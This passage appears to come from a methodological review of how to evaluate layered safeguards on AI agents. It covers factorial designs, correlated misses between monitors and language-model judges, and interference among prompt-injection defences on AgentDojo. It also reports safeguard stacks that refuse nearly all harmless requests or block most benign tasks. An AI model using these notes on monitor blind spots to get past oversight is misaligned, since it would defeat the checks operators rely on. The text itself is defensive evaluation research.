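An experimenter who started with neither and added each one alone would find that the guardrails had no effect and the advisor made results slightly worse. Together, they gave the lowest rate of the four conditions. Part of this interaction may be built into the design, because one of the ten guardrails relays the advisor's vetoes and so has no role without an advisor. It is unclear how much that guardrail contributed, since the advisor in these sessions was supposed only to report.

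These figures come from the results table in *NRT-Bench*, which is more reliable here than the text. In the table, turning the guardrails on in the leaking plant lowered the unsafe-outcome rate by 11.1 points with an advisor (40.3 to 29.2 per cent), but the rate rose by 5.6 points without one. The text attributes the 11.1-point decrease to the plant without an advisor. *NRT-Bench* also concludes that the direction of the guardrails' effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. The corrected figure counts against this, since the direction changes within a single model's results, although the standard error is about 7 points and the increase may be noise. For the advisor, the text reports only the most favourable of the four comparisons, a decrease of 19.4 points in the steady plant with guardrails on.

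### How firm the control-room results are

The standard error of 3.4 is probably too small, because each cell contains two sessions for each of 36 attack strategies, and two sessions with the same strategy are likely to end similarly. If they always ended the same way, 72 sessions would give only as much information as 36, and the standard error would rise to about 4.9. The S×A interaction would still be more than twice its standard error, but G and G×A would fall to about 1.4 times theirs. Even at 3.4, G and G×A only just reach two standard errors. If all seven effects in an experiment were truly zero, the chance that at least one estimate would look that large is more than one in four.

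Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed. They also caution that their sharpest result depends on one cell, which had a single unsafe session. Each of the seven effect estimates uses every cell, so a chance result in one cell shifts them all. If that cell had produced 10 unsafe sessions instead of 1, each effect would have moved by 3.1 points, and the guardrails' main effect would have shrunk from −6.9 to −3.8.

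The attacker wrote new messages for each model, so the grid can't cleanly separate a model's weakness from the attacker's luck against it. Lee and colleagues therefore compared models in a second experiment, which replayed recorded attacks. The grid also has no sessions without an attacker, so some of the 13.9-point scenario effect could come from the leak itself, which would threaten the plant even if nobody sent a misleading message.

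The guardrail factor also combines ten guardrails, so its effect can't show which of them helped. Making each guardrail a separate on/off factor, alongside the scenario and the advisor, would take up to 2^12 = 4,096 cells, or 294,912 sessions at 72 per cell. With that many factors, an experimenter has to run a chosen fraction of the cells.

### Average effects or effects in one configuration

The advisor's near-zero average illustrates a concern that the statistician Jerzy Neyman raised in 1935, as Walwyn and colleagues recount. He objected that experimenters often want the effect of a factor at one particular setting of the others, which a factorial experiment estimates less precisely than the main effect. If an interaction exists but the experiment is too small to detect it, an experimenter may rely on the main effect and be badly wrong. Yates answered that nobody had claimed the main effect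 was the same as the effect at one setting, and that only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction. Elsewhere, he criticized experimenters who vary one factor and guess at the rest for avoiding the problem.

Both had a point, and Neyman's matters a good deal for safety scaffolds because an operator deploys one configuration, not an average of eight. The main effect is a good summary when the interactions are small, but otherwise the operator needs the rates in the individual cells, which have wider margins of error. In the control room, the advisor's effect in any one combination of scenario and guardrails is estimated from 144 sessions instead of 576, so its standard error is about twice as large on average. Yates's reply still holds, because without the other cells the operator wouldn't know that the average was misleading.

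Experimenters can misread a coefficient if they don't know how the factors were coded. Much statistical software codes "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. In a model with all the product terms, the advisor's coefficient is then its effect when every other factor is at 0. For the control room, that is the change in the steady plant without guardrails, 18.1 − 26.4 = −8.3 points, rather than the average effect of −2.8. The S×A coefficient becomes 25.0 points instead of 11.1, because it is now the whole difference between the advisor's effects in the two scenarios with guardrails off, rather than half the average difference. Either coding is valid, but a report should state which one it uses. Printing the eight cell rates lets readers calculate the effects under either coding.

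### When testing one safeguard at a time is reasonable

An ablation is the right experiment if an operator has already settled on a scaffold and only wants to know whether to drop one expensive monitor. It compares the scaffold with and without that monitor. The operator doesn't need to know what the monitor would do in other scaffolds.

One-at-a-time testing can also be a good way to search for a better configuration. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) studied an adaptive version in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*. The experimenter measures a baseline, changes one factor, keeps the change if the response improves and reverses it if not, and then moves on to the next factor. The experimenter therefore tests each new change alongside the best settings found so far.

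Frey and colleagues simulated this procedure on data from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering, covering 66 responses. They compared it with using orthogonal arrays, balanced sets of about as many configurations, to estimate main effects and then pick the best level of each factor. The table gives the average share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, with the adaptive method first. Interaction strength is the interactions' share of the variation that the factors cause, and noise is measured relative to the typical size of that variation.

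| Interaction strength | No noise | Noise half as large | Noise equally large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | 100 / 99% | 89 / 92% | 69 / 75% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 96 / 90% | 83 / 84% | 64 / 70% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 86 / 67% | 72 / 64% | 56 / 50% |
| Above 0.5 | 80 / 39% | 70 / 35% | 59 / 35% |

The adaptive method did better when there was little noise or when interactions were strong, even though it can't estimate interactions. One explanation that Frey and colleagues suggest is that it benefits from interactions without measuring them, because it tests each change with the other factors at the settings that will be kept. The orthogonal arrays were too small to separate main effects from interactions, so strong interactions distorted their estimates of main effects.

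By the same measure, the control-room grid has an interaction strength of about 0.43, which would favour the adaptive method. However, the measure counts the scenario as a factor, and operators can't choose the scenario. Noise is a larger obstacle. Each session ends either safely or unsafely, so the noise in a single session is about four times the typical difference between cells, far more than in any of the simulations. An experimenter who changed a safeguard after every few sessions would therefore mostly be responding to chance. With 72 sessions per cell, the ratio falls to about one half.

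The simulations also covered only systems with six or fewer factors. Because the adaptive method tests configurations in sequence, the experimenter has to rerun the current best configuration alongside each new one to keep the comparison within a block.

The result can also depend on where the search begins. Averaged over both control-room scenarios, the rate is 25.0 per cent with no guardrails and no advisor, and adding either one alone does not lower it, so a search that starts there may stop. The rate is 15.3 per cent with both, and removing either one raises it, so a search that starts with both keeps them. Running the search once from each end is an easy precaution. If the two searches end at different configurations and the difference in their rates is larger than the noise, the safeguards interact, and the factors on which the configurations differ are worth testing in a full factorial.

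## Independence, correlation and the choice of scale

Suppose a harm occurs in 40 per cent of runs with no safeguards, 20 per cent with either of two safeguards alone, and 10 per cent with both. Whether the two safeguards interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects.

| Scale | Second safeguard's effect without the first | Its effect with the first | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
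| Probability | 20 − 40 = −20 points | 10 − 20 = −10 points | +10 points |
| Log of the probability | ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 | ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 | 0 |
| Log-odds | ln(0.250/0.667) = −0.98 | ln(0.111/0.250) = −0.81 | +0.17 |

The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The interaction in the table is the difference between the two effects, which is twice the figure from Yates's formula.

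Each safeguard halves the rate whether or not the other is present, so the log scale shows no interaction. On the probability scale, the second safeguard prevents fewer harms when the first is on because fewer remain to prevent. In general, if two safeguards multiply a starting rate p by u and v, the interaction on the probability scale is

puv − pu − pv + p = p(1 − u)(1 − v)

which is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 here, and is positive whenever both safeguards help. The reverse also holds. If the effects a and b simply add, the four rates are p, p + a, p + b and p + a + b, and

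p(p + a + b) − (p + a)(p + b) = −ab

which would have to be zero for the log scale to show no interaction. Two safeguards that both have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of these scales. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is fairly uninteresting, since it means only that both factors do something.

An interaction can be positive on the additive scale but negative on the multiplicative scale. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.5 per cent with both. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 3 percentage points, but the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios.

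### Which scale answers which question

An operator deciding where to spend money needs the probability scale, because differences on that scale show how many harms are prevented. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 per cent in one group and from 4 to 10 per cent in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but the doses would cure three extra people in the first and six in the second. Similarly, if human review halves the unsafe-outcome rate on two kinds of task, it prevents more harm per run on the riskier kind, which the ratios alone would not show.

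The log scale suits the mechanistic question of whether the second safeguard catches the same share of the cases that get past the first as it does of all cases. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, also prefers the multiplicative model when factors act in successive stages, as many safeguards do.

Log-odds are mainly a convenience. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses them to keep its predictions between 0 and 1. Counting safe runs instead of unsafe ones also only reverses the sign of a log-odds interaction. On the log scale it can change the size as well. In the opening example, the log of the unsafe rate has no interaction, but the log of the safe rate (60, 80, 80 and 90 per cent) has one of −0.17. If harm is rare, log and log-odds nearly agree. Dividing all four unsafe rates by ten shrinks the log-odds interaction to +0.01, where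 the log interaction is still zero. If harm is common, the product term in a logistic regression measures neither the number of extra harms prevented nor the departure from independence, and an experimenter who wants either should calculate it from the four rates.

Some interactions are present whatever scale is chosen. The control-room advisor lowered the unsafe-outcome rate when the plant was steady and raised it during the leak, and changing the scale cannot turn a decrease into an increase.

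### The independence rule in pharmacology

Pharmacologists face the same problem when they ask whether two drugs strengthen each other. Their usual reference point is Bliss independence, which assumes that if two drugs act independently, the fraction that survives both is the product of the fractions that survive each alone. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold a tumour to 40 per cent of its normal growth. Together they should hold it to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. Less growth than that counts as synergy, and more counts as antagonism.

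Bliss independence is the same as zero interaction on the log scale. Each safeguard in the opening example lets half the harms through, so under Bliss independence both together should let through a quarter of the original 40 per cent, or 10 per cent, which matches the observed rate.

The main alternative, Loewe additivity, treats two drugs as if they were doses of one. According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, the original papers defined Bliss for drugs with different targets and Loewe for drugs with the same target, though people often present the two as rivals. The distinction carries over to safeguards reasonably well. A second check by the same language model with the same instructions is more like a larger dose than a new drug, so there is little reason to expect the miss rates of the two checks to multiply.

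Bliss's own model allowed for dependence by including a correlation between an organism's susceptibilities to the two drugs (Vakil and Trappe, 2019, *Drug Combinations*). When the correlation is 0, the model gives the product rule, and when it is 1, the weaker drug adds nothing.

### The joint failure rate of two safeguards

We can derive the correlation term for safeguards from two monitors that inspect the same harmful actions. Let A equal 1 if the first monitor misses an action and 0 if it catches it, and let B be the same for the second. The average of A is the first monitor's miss rate, p₁, and the average of B is the second's, p₂. The product AB equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

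The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus p₁p₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which for variables that are only 0 or 1 are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the probability that both monitors miss a harmful action is 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.183, or about 0.17. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts misses from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent, rather than to the 6 per cent an operator would expect if they assumed independence. The second monitor misses 30 per cent of all harmful actions, but about 85 per cent of those that the first monitor missed.

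Even a weak correlation between monitors' misses matters when misses are rare. Two monitors that each miss 1 per cent of harmful actions should both miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about 11 in 10,000 if their misses are correlated at r = 0.1.

The correlation between two monitors' misses can't reach 1 unless their miss rates are equal, because the rate at which both miss can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. In the example the maximum is about 0.76, so a correlation of 0.6 is closer to complete overlap than it looks. A low correlation between a very good monitor and a poor one is therefore weak evidence that their errors are unrelated.

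Correlation between the monitors lowers the combined false-alarm rate. A harmless action goes through only if neither monitor stops it, so the combined rate is the sum of the two rates minus the rate at which both stop the same action. If each monitor stops 10 per cent of harmless actions, together they stop 19 per cent when their false alarms are independent and 14.5 per cent when the correlation is r = 0.5.

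### Difficulty as a source of correlation

Two monitors can fail together without sharing any code, training data or blind spot. Suppose a quarter of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each monitor misses 80 per cent of the hard ones, independently of the other, and none of the rest. Each monitor then misses 20 per cent overall, so the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 4 per cent. The true rate is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 per cent, and the correlation between the monitors' misses, r, is 0.75.

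Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make it more reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises the history. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that inputs which are difficult for everyone make independently written versions fail together, and Knight and Leveson measured the effect in 27 such programs. Littlewood and Miller then showed that forcing teams to use different methods can, in principle, make versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

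The cause of the correlation matters for deciding what to do next, although it doesn't affect the joint miss rate on a given set of cases. If the cause is that some cases are harder than others, replacing one monitor with another of the same quality won't help much, and the correlation will change when the mix of easy and hard cases does.

### Rules and language-model judges on agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests the product rule on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges.

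| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

By the formula above, the two judges have a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also expresses the result as an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the pair is worth much less than two layers. With escalations to a human counted as misses, every pair of judges came out between 1.2 and 1.5, and every pairing of the rules with a judge between 1.8 and 2.1. Buying judges from different companies did not help: a judge from a third vendor was about as correlated with the others as judges from the same vendor were with one another.

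Yang does not conclude that rules and judges are independent, because the data contained too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang had decided in advance to accept independence if the correlation was clearly below 0.30. The rule pairs passed this test, but so did a pair of judges that were plainly correlated, so Yang discarded it. Every safeguard missed most of a set of command-line scripts from another team, and on these scripts the rule pairs were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The study also did not include an adversary who adapts to the safeguards.

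A safeguard whose errors are independent of a judge's can still miss much of what the judge misses. The rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in a set of cloud and infrastructure cases that they were not written for, so they would let through about half of whatever a judge missed there, even if their errors were unrelated to the judge's. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent but caught nothing that had got past any three judges. A safeguard's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a scaffold.

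One judge deferred to human review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent, the lowest of the four judges, if review counts as a catch, and 9.8 per cent if it counts as a miss. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in each case counting review as a catch favoured the judge that deferred most. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available and how often that reviewer decides correctly, so an experiment without reviewers should report both rates.

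### Three quantities in a study of seven safeguards

Yang's formula-based comparisons use recorded actions, so every safeguard sees the same input. An adversary may instead try something different against each safeguard, and safeguards in a working scaffold may change one another's inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that these situations call for:

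- Shared vulnerability is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the adversary tailors the attempt to each.
- Joint failure is whether two safeguards fail on the same input. This is the quantity in the formula.
- The assembled rate is how often harm gets through when the adversary faces the whole scaffold.

None of the three can replace another. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around a chat model, using 100 harmful requests. They mainly used Vicuna-7B and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b. Both are small open models from 2023, and they were tested on single requests rather than as agents with tools, so the distinctions are more useful today than the specific rates.

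To test for shared vulnerability, they first attacked the model three times with no safeguards. Across the 100 requests, success in one attempt correlated with success in another at 0.620 on average, which served as the baseline. The strongest safeguard was a separate model that classifies requests and responses. Among the 15 of 21 safeguard pairs that excluded it, correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646. The largest exceeded the baseline by only 0.026, while the three baseline estimates differed by up to 0.094, so the data can't distinguish any pair's correlation from the baseline. Without that baseline, the correlations among the 15 pairs would have looked like strong evidence of shared vulnerability.

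The difficulty of the requests accounts for much of this correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

log-odds of harm = αd + ui

where αd depends only on the safeguard and ui only on the request. With nothing in common but difficulty, the 15 pairs would have an average correlation of 0.487, which is 83 per cent of the observed 0.585. A different method, which adjusts for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, attributes 71 per cent to difficulty. On Llama-2 that second figure was only 34 per cent. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges also ranged widely, from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on which other safeguards served to measure difficulty and on how deferrals counted. It seems safe to say that difficulty matters a great deal, but no single percentage carries over to another scaffold.

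Measuring joint failure also requires a baseline run of the same inputs without safeguards. On 800 shared inputs, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither intervened on any input and both returned whatever the unprotected model produced. The baseline run reveals this inactivity, which could otherwise be mistaken for a common way of failing.

The assembled safeguards let harm through more often than the separate tests suggested. When tested separately, the six safeguards other than the strongest all failed on the same 47 per cent of requests, so a scaffold of those six should have let harm through at that rate. It let harm through on 57 per cent, which was still better than the 65 per cent for the best of the six alone.

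The gap was larger for harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests, so the predicted false-refusal rate was 0.60. The assembled scaffold refused 83, including all 60 of these. The other 23 had not been refused under any single safeguard, which can happen when one safeguard changes another's input. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the assembled scaffold refused 398.

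Alotaibi and Ahmed compare the measured refusal rate of 0.83 with the 0.81 they would expect if the seven safeguards refused independently. That comparison is a little misleading, because the unprotected model already refused 8 of the 100 requests and the calculation counts those refusals seven times, once for each safeguard. Counting them once, and assuming the model still refuses those requests under every safeguard, lowers the independent prediction to about 0.68. The measured rate is then well above the prediction instead of roughly equal to it, which strengthens the case for testing the assembled scaffold.

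### Floor effects

All these comparisons require enough failures to measure a difference. The scaffold of seven safeguards let harm through on 2 per cent of requests, which matched the predicted rate, while the strongest safeguard alone let harm through on 3 per cent. These rates are too low and too close to show whether the other six safeguards contributed anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without the strongest one.

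The eight-arm factorial in *PACE* shows how a floor hides the contribution of individual safeguards. Its three components work at the point where an agent is about to call a tool. Path confinement tries to cut routes by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful action. The authority check compares the call's effects with what the user's request allows, and it can restore a call that path confinement blocked. Boundary adaptation mainly reduces needless refusals. The experiment covered 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. Results for two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and PASB, were:

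| Components on | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, PASB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Path | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Authority | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Boundary | 33.3% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Path and authority | 0.0% | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| Path and boundary | 0.0% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| Authority and boundary | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
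| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, path confinement cuts attack success by 37.4 points on its own and by nothing when the authority check is on. Its main effect is −17.7 points. The two components have a large interaction on the probability scale, but this is inevitable because attack success is already zero with the authority check on. The interaction can't be calculated on the log scale because zero has no logarithm. The table would look the same whether the two components miss entirely different attacks or exactly the same ones.

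An observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. With no successes in 198 AgentDojo cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, even if the cases are independent. If two scaffolds both have true rates within that range, one could be ten times safer than the other without the experiment showing it.

*PACE* attributes most of the security gain to the authority check. The evidence is clearest on PASB, where path confinement alone leaves an attack success rate of 31.0 per cent and the authority check reduces it to zero. On AgentDojo both reach zero, but path confinement does so by stopping most of the work, so the two differ only in completion rate. *PACE* also acknowledges that several smaller combinations match the full system's attack success rate, so the experiment does not show a security benefit from having all three components.

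A strong safeguard makes others harder to evaluate well before the unsafe-outcome rate reaches zero. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, prove that if two treatments multiply a risk independently, making one of them more effective always reduces a trial's power to detect the other's effect. If a safeguard halves the unsafe-outcome rate, its effect is fairly easy to detect when the rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If a stronger safeguard has already reduced the rate to 4 per cent, detecting the fall from 4 to 2 takes more than 14 times as many runs.

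An experimenter can use harder cases, temporarily remove the strongest safeguard, or measure attempted violations as well as completed ones. Tests with harder cases or a weaker scaffold don't measure quite what the operator wants to know, so the final configuration still needs its own test. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest running the unprotected model under attack and on harmless requests before starting, two checks that take little effort. Their results on Llama-2 show why both are necessary. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded on only about 15 per cent of requests, which left little room for improvement, and the model already refused half of the harmless requests. The assembled scaffold refused all of the harmless requests, so the false-refusal rate could rise no further.

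## How one safeguard disrupts another

Safeguards in the same scaffold work on shared text. A filter may rewrite a file before the agent reads it, and a monitor may then judge an action the agent took based on the rewritten version. The agent can still fail even when each safeguard works as designed.

Chen and colleagues built *DefenseComposer* to study such failures. They put 13 published defences into one harness and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent. They ran each configuration 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one, covering six kinds of attack. They tested 66 configurations, for a total of 18,480 runs. Testing all 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four defences would have taken 5.3 million runs.

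### Five factorials in one experiment

The 66 configurations come from five "source stacks" of four defences each, which together include all 13 defences. For each source stack, Chen and colleagues ran all 15 non-empty subsets, always in the same order. Adding the undefended agent gives all 16 on-off combinations of the four defences, a complete 2⁴ factorial. The five factorials have 80 cells in total, but only 66 distinct configurations, because they share the undefended agent and some smaller stacks.

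Averaging the published results by the number of defences gives:

| Defences | Stacks tested | Average benign completion | Average attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 13 | 71.7% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 27 | 57.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 42.8% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 29.0% | 1.9% |

Going from two defences to four cuts average attack success by another 2.3 points and average benign completion by nearly 29 points. Individual stacks vary a lot around these averages. Among the five stacks with four defences, benign completion ranges from 5.0 to 57.5 per cent.

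The source stacks include only 27 of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen defences, so the best pair may well be untested. Results for one pair are also a poor predictor of results for a similar pair. For example, Delimiters and Spotlighting both mark text from outside sources as untrusted. The agent completes 82.5 per cent of benign tasks when Delimiters is combined with CommandSans, which deletes command-like text from tool results, but only 20.0 per cent when Spotlighting is combined with CommandSans.

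### A pair that does better than either part

Chen and colleagues' best-known pair combines Delimiters with ToolFilter, which restricts the agent to tools that look relevant to the task. Completion under attack was:

| | Without ToolFilter | With ToolFilter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Delimiters | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| With Delimiters | 48.3% | 75.0% |

An experimenter who added each defence alone to the unprotected agent would see losses of 15.5 and 10.9 points and would probably reject both. If those losses simply added, the pair would complete 37.4 per cent of attacked tasks. It completed 75.0 per cent, so the interaction is

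75.0 − 48.3 − 52.9 + 63.8 = +37.6 points

or half that by Yates's formula. Each defence hurts without the other and helps with it, so no change of scale removes the interaction. Testing parts separately is nevertheless common: *Deletion Is Not Substitution* found that 16 of the 19 layered defences it examined measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Here, removal from the pair would have shown that both parts matter, but testing each in isolation would not.

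The interaction is too large to dismiss as noise. Even if all six attacked runs on a task always ended the same way, the interaction's standard error would be only about 15 points. But the interaction may reflect how Delimiters performed alone more than how the pair worked together. The same calculation for the two other pairs that include Delimiters gives +33.8 points with SecInfer, another text defence, and +35.0 with CommandSans. It seems unlikely that three such different partners all work equally well with Delimiters. The simpler explanation is that something went wrong when Delimiters ran alone under attack, since it completed 92.5 per cent of benign tasks.

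The pair's advantage over the unprotected agent is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues later ran both on a second sample of the same size and published pooled rates for the two samples. Subtracting the first sample shows that the unprotected agent did better on the second, completing about 59 per cent of tasks under attack against 54 per cent for the pair. They did not rerun each defence alone, so the size of the interaction on the new sample is unknown.

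ToolFilter's own effect also varies. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from other AgentDojo logs, in which a tool filter alone did not reduce task completion. Agents completed 56.1 per cent of attacked tasks with the filter and 51.0 per cent with no defence.

### A stack that stops almost all work

The source stack with the lowest completion rate has four defences. Spotlighting (S) adds markers to untrusted text, PromptArmor (P) neutralises suspicious text in tool results, TaskShield (T) checks whether a proposed tool call serves the user's task, and CommandSans (C) cleans tool results a second time. The benign completion rates for all 16 combinations were:

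| | Neither P nor C | P | C | P and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither S nor T | 80.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| S | 67.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| T | 57.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| S and T | 72.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The full stack completes 75 points less than the unprotected agent. How much of that loss each defence seems to cause depends on the comparison:

| Defence | Added to no defences | Added to the other three | Main effect | Shapley value |
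| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | −12.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −17.1 |
| PromptArmor | −7.5 | −5.0 | −3.8 | −4.6 |
| TaskShield | −22.5 | −47.5 | −19.4 | −24.6 |
| CommandSans | −7.5 | −52.5 | −28.1 | −28.8 |

CommandSans ties for the smallest loss in the first column and has the largest in the second. The first column adds up to 50 points, which leaves a third of the total loss unexplained. The second adds up to 122.5 points, which counts much of the total loss more than once.

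*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same difficulty with failures that occur only when two steps of a run both go wrong. Each step looks either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on what happens to the other. Shah addresses this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. The last column of the table shows the Shapley values for the safeguards, which add up to exactly 75 points.

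The factorial also shows which combinations do the damage. If all the runs were independent, each effect would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Using the same tasks in every cell probably makes it smaller. Four interactions exceed twice that figure:

| Interaction | Effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| S×C | −13.8 |
| T×C | −12.5 |
| S×P×C | +10.0 |
| P×T×C | −8.8 |

These figures follow Yates's convention, so the S×C value comparable to the +37.6 above is −27.5. CommandSans lowers the score by an average of 5 points when Spotlighting and TaskShield are both off, and by 57.5 points when both are on.

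Both three-way interactions involve PromptArmor. Adding it to Spotlighting and CommandSans raises completion from 20.0 to 52.5 per cent, while adding it to TaskShield and CommandSans lowers completion from 50.0 to 22.5 per cent. PromptArmor's small main effect doesn't show either change. The P×T×C figure is the least certain of the four, since in a table of 15 effects some could look large by chance.

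### The audit of 38 failures

Chen and colleagues examined the 38 benign tasks that failed under the full stack. They compared the trace (the step-by-step record of the run) for each task with traces of the same task under each defence alone and under smaller stacks. Three of the researchers then agreed on a label for each failure.

| Label | Meaning | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-component block | One defence alone produces the same failure | 6 |
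| Compounding block | No defence alone produces the failure, but the full stack does | 18 |
| Upstream-induced refusal or rewrite | One defence changes information that another later uses | 12 |
| Unclear | The traces do not support a stable label | 2 |

They attribute the compounding blocks and the upstream-induced failures, 30 of the 38, to interaction. They assigned the labels by hand and settled disagreements by discussion, but didn't report a rate of agreement, so we can't tell how often another team would choose the same labels.

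The labels also leave out tasks the agent fails anyway. The unprotected agent failed 8 of the 40 tasks, and the full stack finished only 2, so at least 6 of the 38 failures were on tasks the agent had also failed without defences. The count of 30 is right only if nearly all of these failures are among the 8 with other labels. Chen and colleagues also chose this stack for its very low completion rate, so the 79 per cent figure does not estimate how often interaction causes failures in other stacks.

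### Lost information, wrong order and excessive scope

From the traces and from attempts at repair, Chen and colleagues identify three causes of these failures.

A safeguard can fail when the information it needs is altered or missing. In a Slack task, the agent had to post an exact message, but a paraphrasing defence had reworded the user's request. The agent posted the reworded message, and TaskShield could not catch the error because it had the same reworded request. In another run of this task, the agent read the membership lists of four channels and correctly chose the largest. The harness did not pass those lists to TaskShield, so TaskShield could not verify the choice and blocked the message. Supplying the lists solved the problem in three repeated comparisons, and withholding only the lists brought the block back.

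The second failure also occurred with TaskShield alone, so the fault was in how the harness connected that one defence. A safeguard can keep information from the agent on its own. In *ORBIT* (2026), one defence had a separate model summarise tool results before the main model saw them, and the share of multi-issue coding tasks that agents resolved fell by 9.2 points.

Another cause is the order in which the defences run. CommandSans skips very short strings, but Spotlighting's markers make them longer. This explains the earlier example, in which the agent had to copy the title "Help me". When Spotlighting ran first, its markers made the title long enough for CommandSans to clean, and CommandSans deleted "Help" as an instruction. The agent copied the title correctly four times out of four when CommandSans ran first.

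The remaining cause is a defence that changes more than it should. In an office task, the agent needed to add text to a file with the identifier "3". Spotlighting attached its marker to the identifier, the agent passed the marked version to the editing tool, and the tool reported that no such file existed. When Chen and colleagues exempted file identifiers from marking, the first write succeeded.

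A small 2 × 2 comparison on a different tool result then tested which safeguard needed to exempt identifiers. Identifiers were exempted from Spotlighting, from CommandSans, from both or from neither. They stayed intact whenever they were exempt from Spotlighting, and exempting them only from CommandSans made no difference. Spotlighting is therefore what damages the identifiers. The two safeguards also interact, because an identifier marked by Spotlighting no longer passes CommandSans's check for purely numeric values, which caused two extra cleaning calls.

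### Measuring the effect of order

Changing the order of two safeguards doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues found that PromptArmor and CommandSans, run in either order, removed details the tasks needed. Their evidence on order comes only from individual tasks, because the 66 configurations never include the same pair in both orders.

The factorial could also test order with only 160 more benign runs. Four of its 16 cells contain both Spotlighting and CommandSans. Rerunning those four with the order of the two swapped would show the average effect of order and whether that effect depends on PromptArmor or TaskShield.

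Until someone runs such a test, researchers shouldn't assume that results for one order hold for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system. Running safeguards in parallel doesn't avoid the problem. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, warns that guardrails that alter the input can give wrong results in parallel and recommends running those guardrails in sequence.

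A similar problem arises with defences trained into a model. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models on ordered pairs of defences for safety, privacy and fairness. In 57 of 144 cases, the second defence improved on its own target but weakened the first. They conclude that compatibility depends on order, because reversing a pair often changed the result. However, they score each order on the defence applied first, so the two orders are compared on different outcomes. A cleaner test would compare both final models on both defences. Each case also comes from a single training run.

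### From an interaction to its cause

A factorial experiment can show that Spotlighting and CommandSans lose more tasks together than their separate effects predict, but it can't identify what to fix. An engineer can find that in the traces if the harness logs what each safeguard receives and passes on. The experimenter takes a task that succeeds under each safeguard alone but fails under both, then compares the runs to find the first difference in text or tool calls that affects the outcome. In the file example, that difference is the altered identifier.

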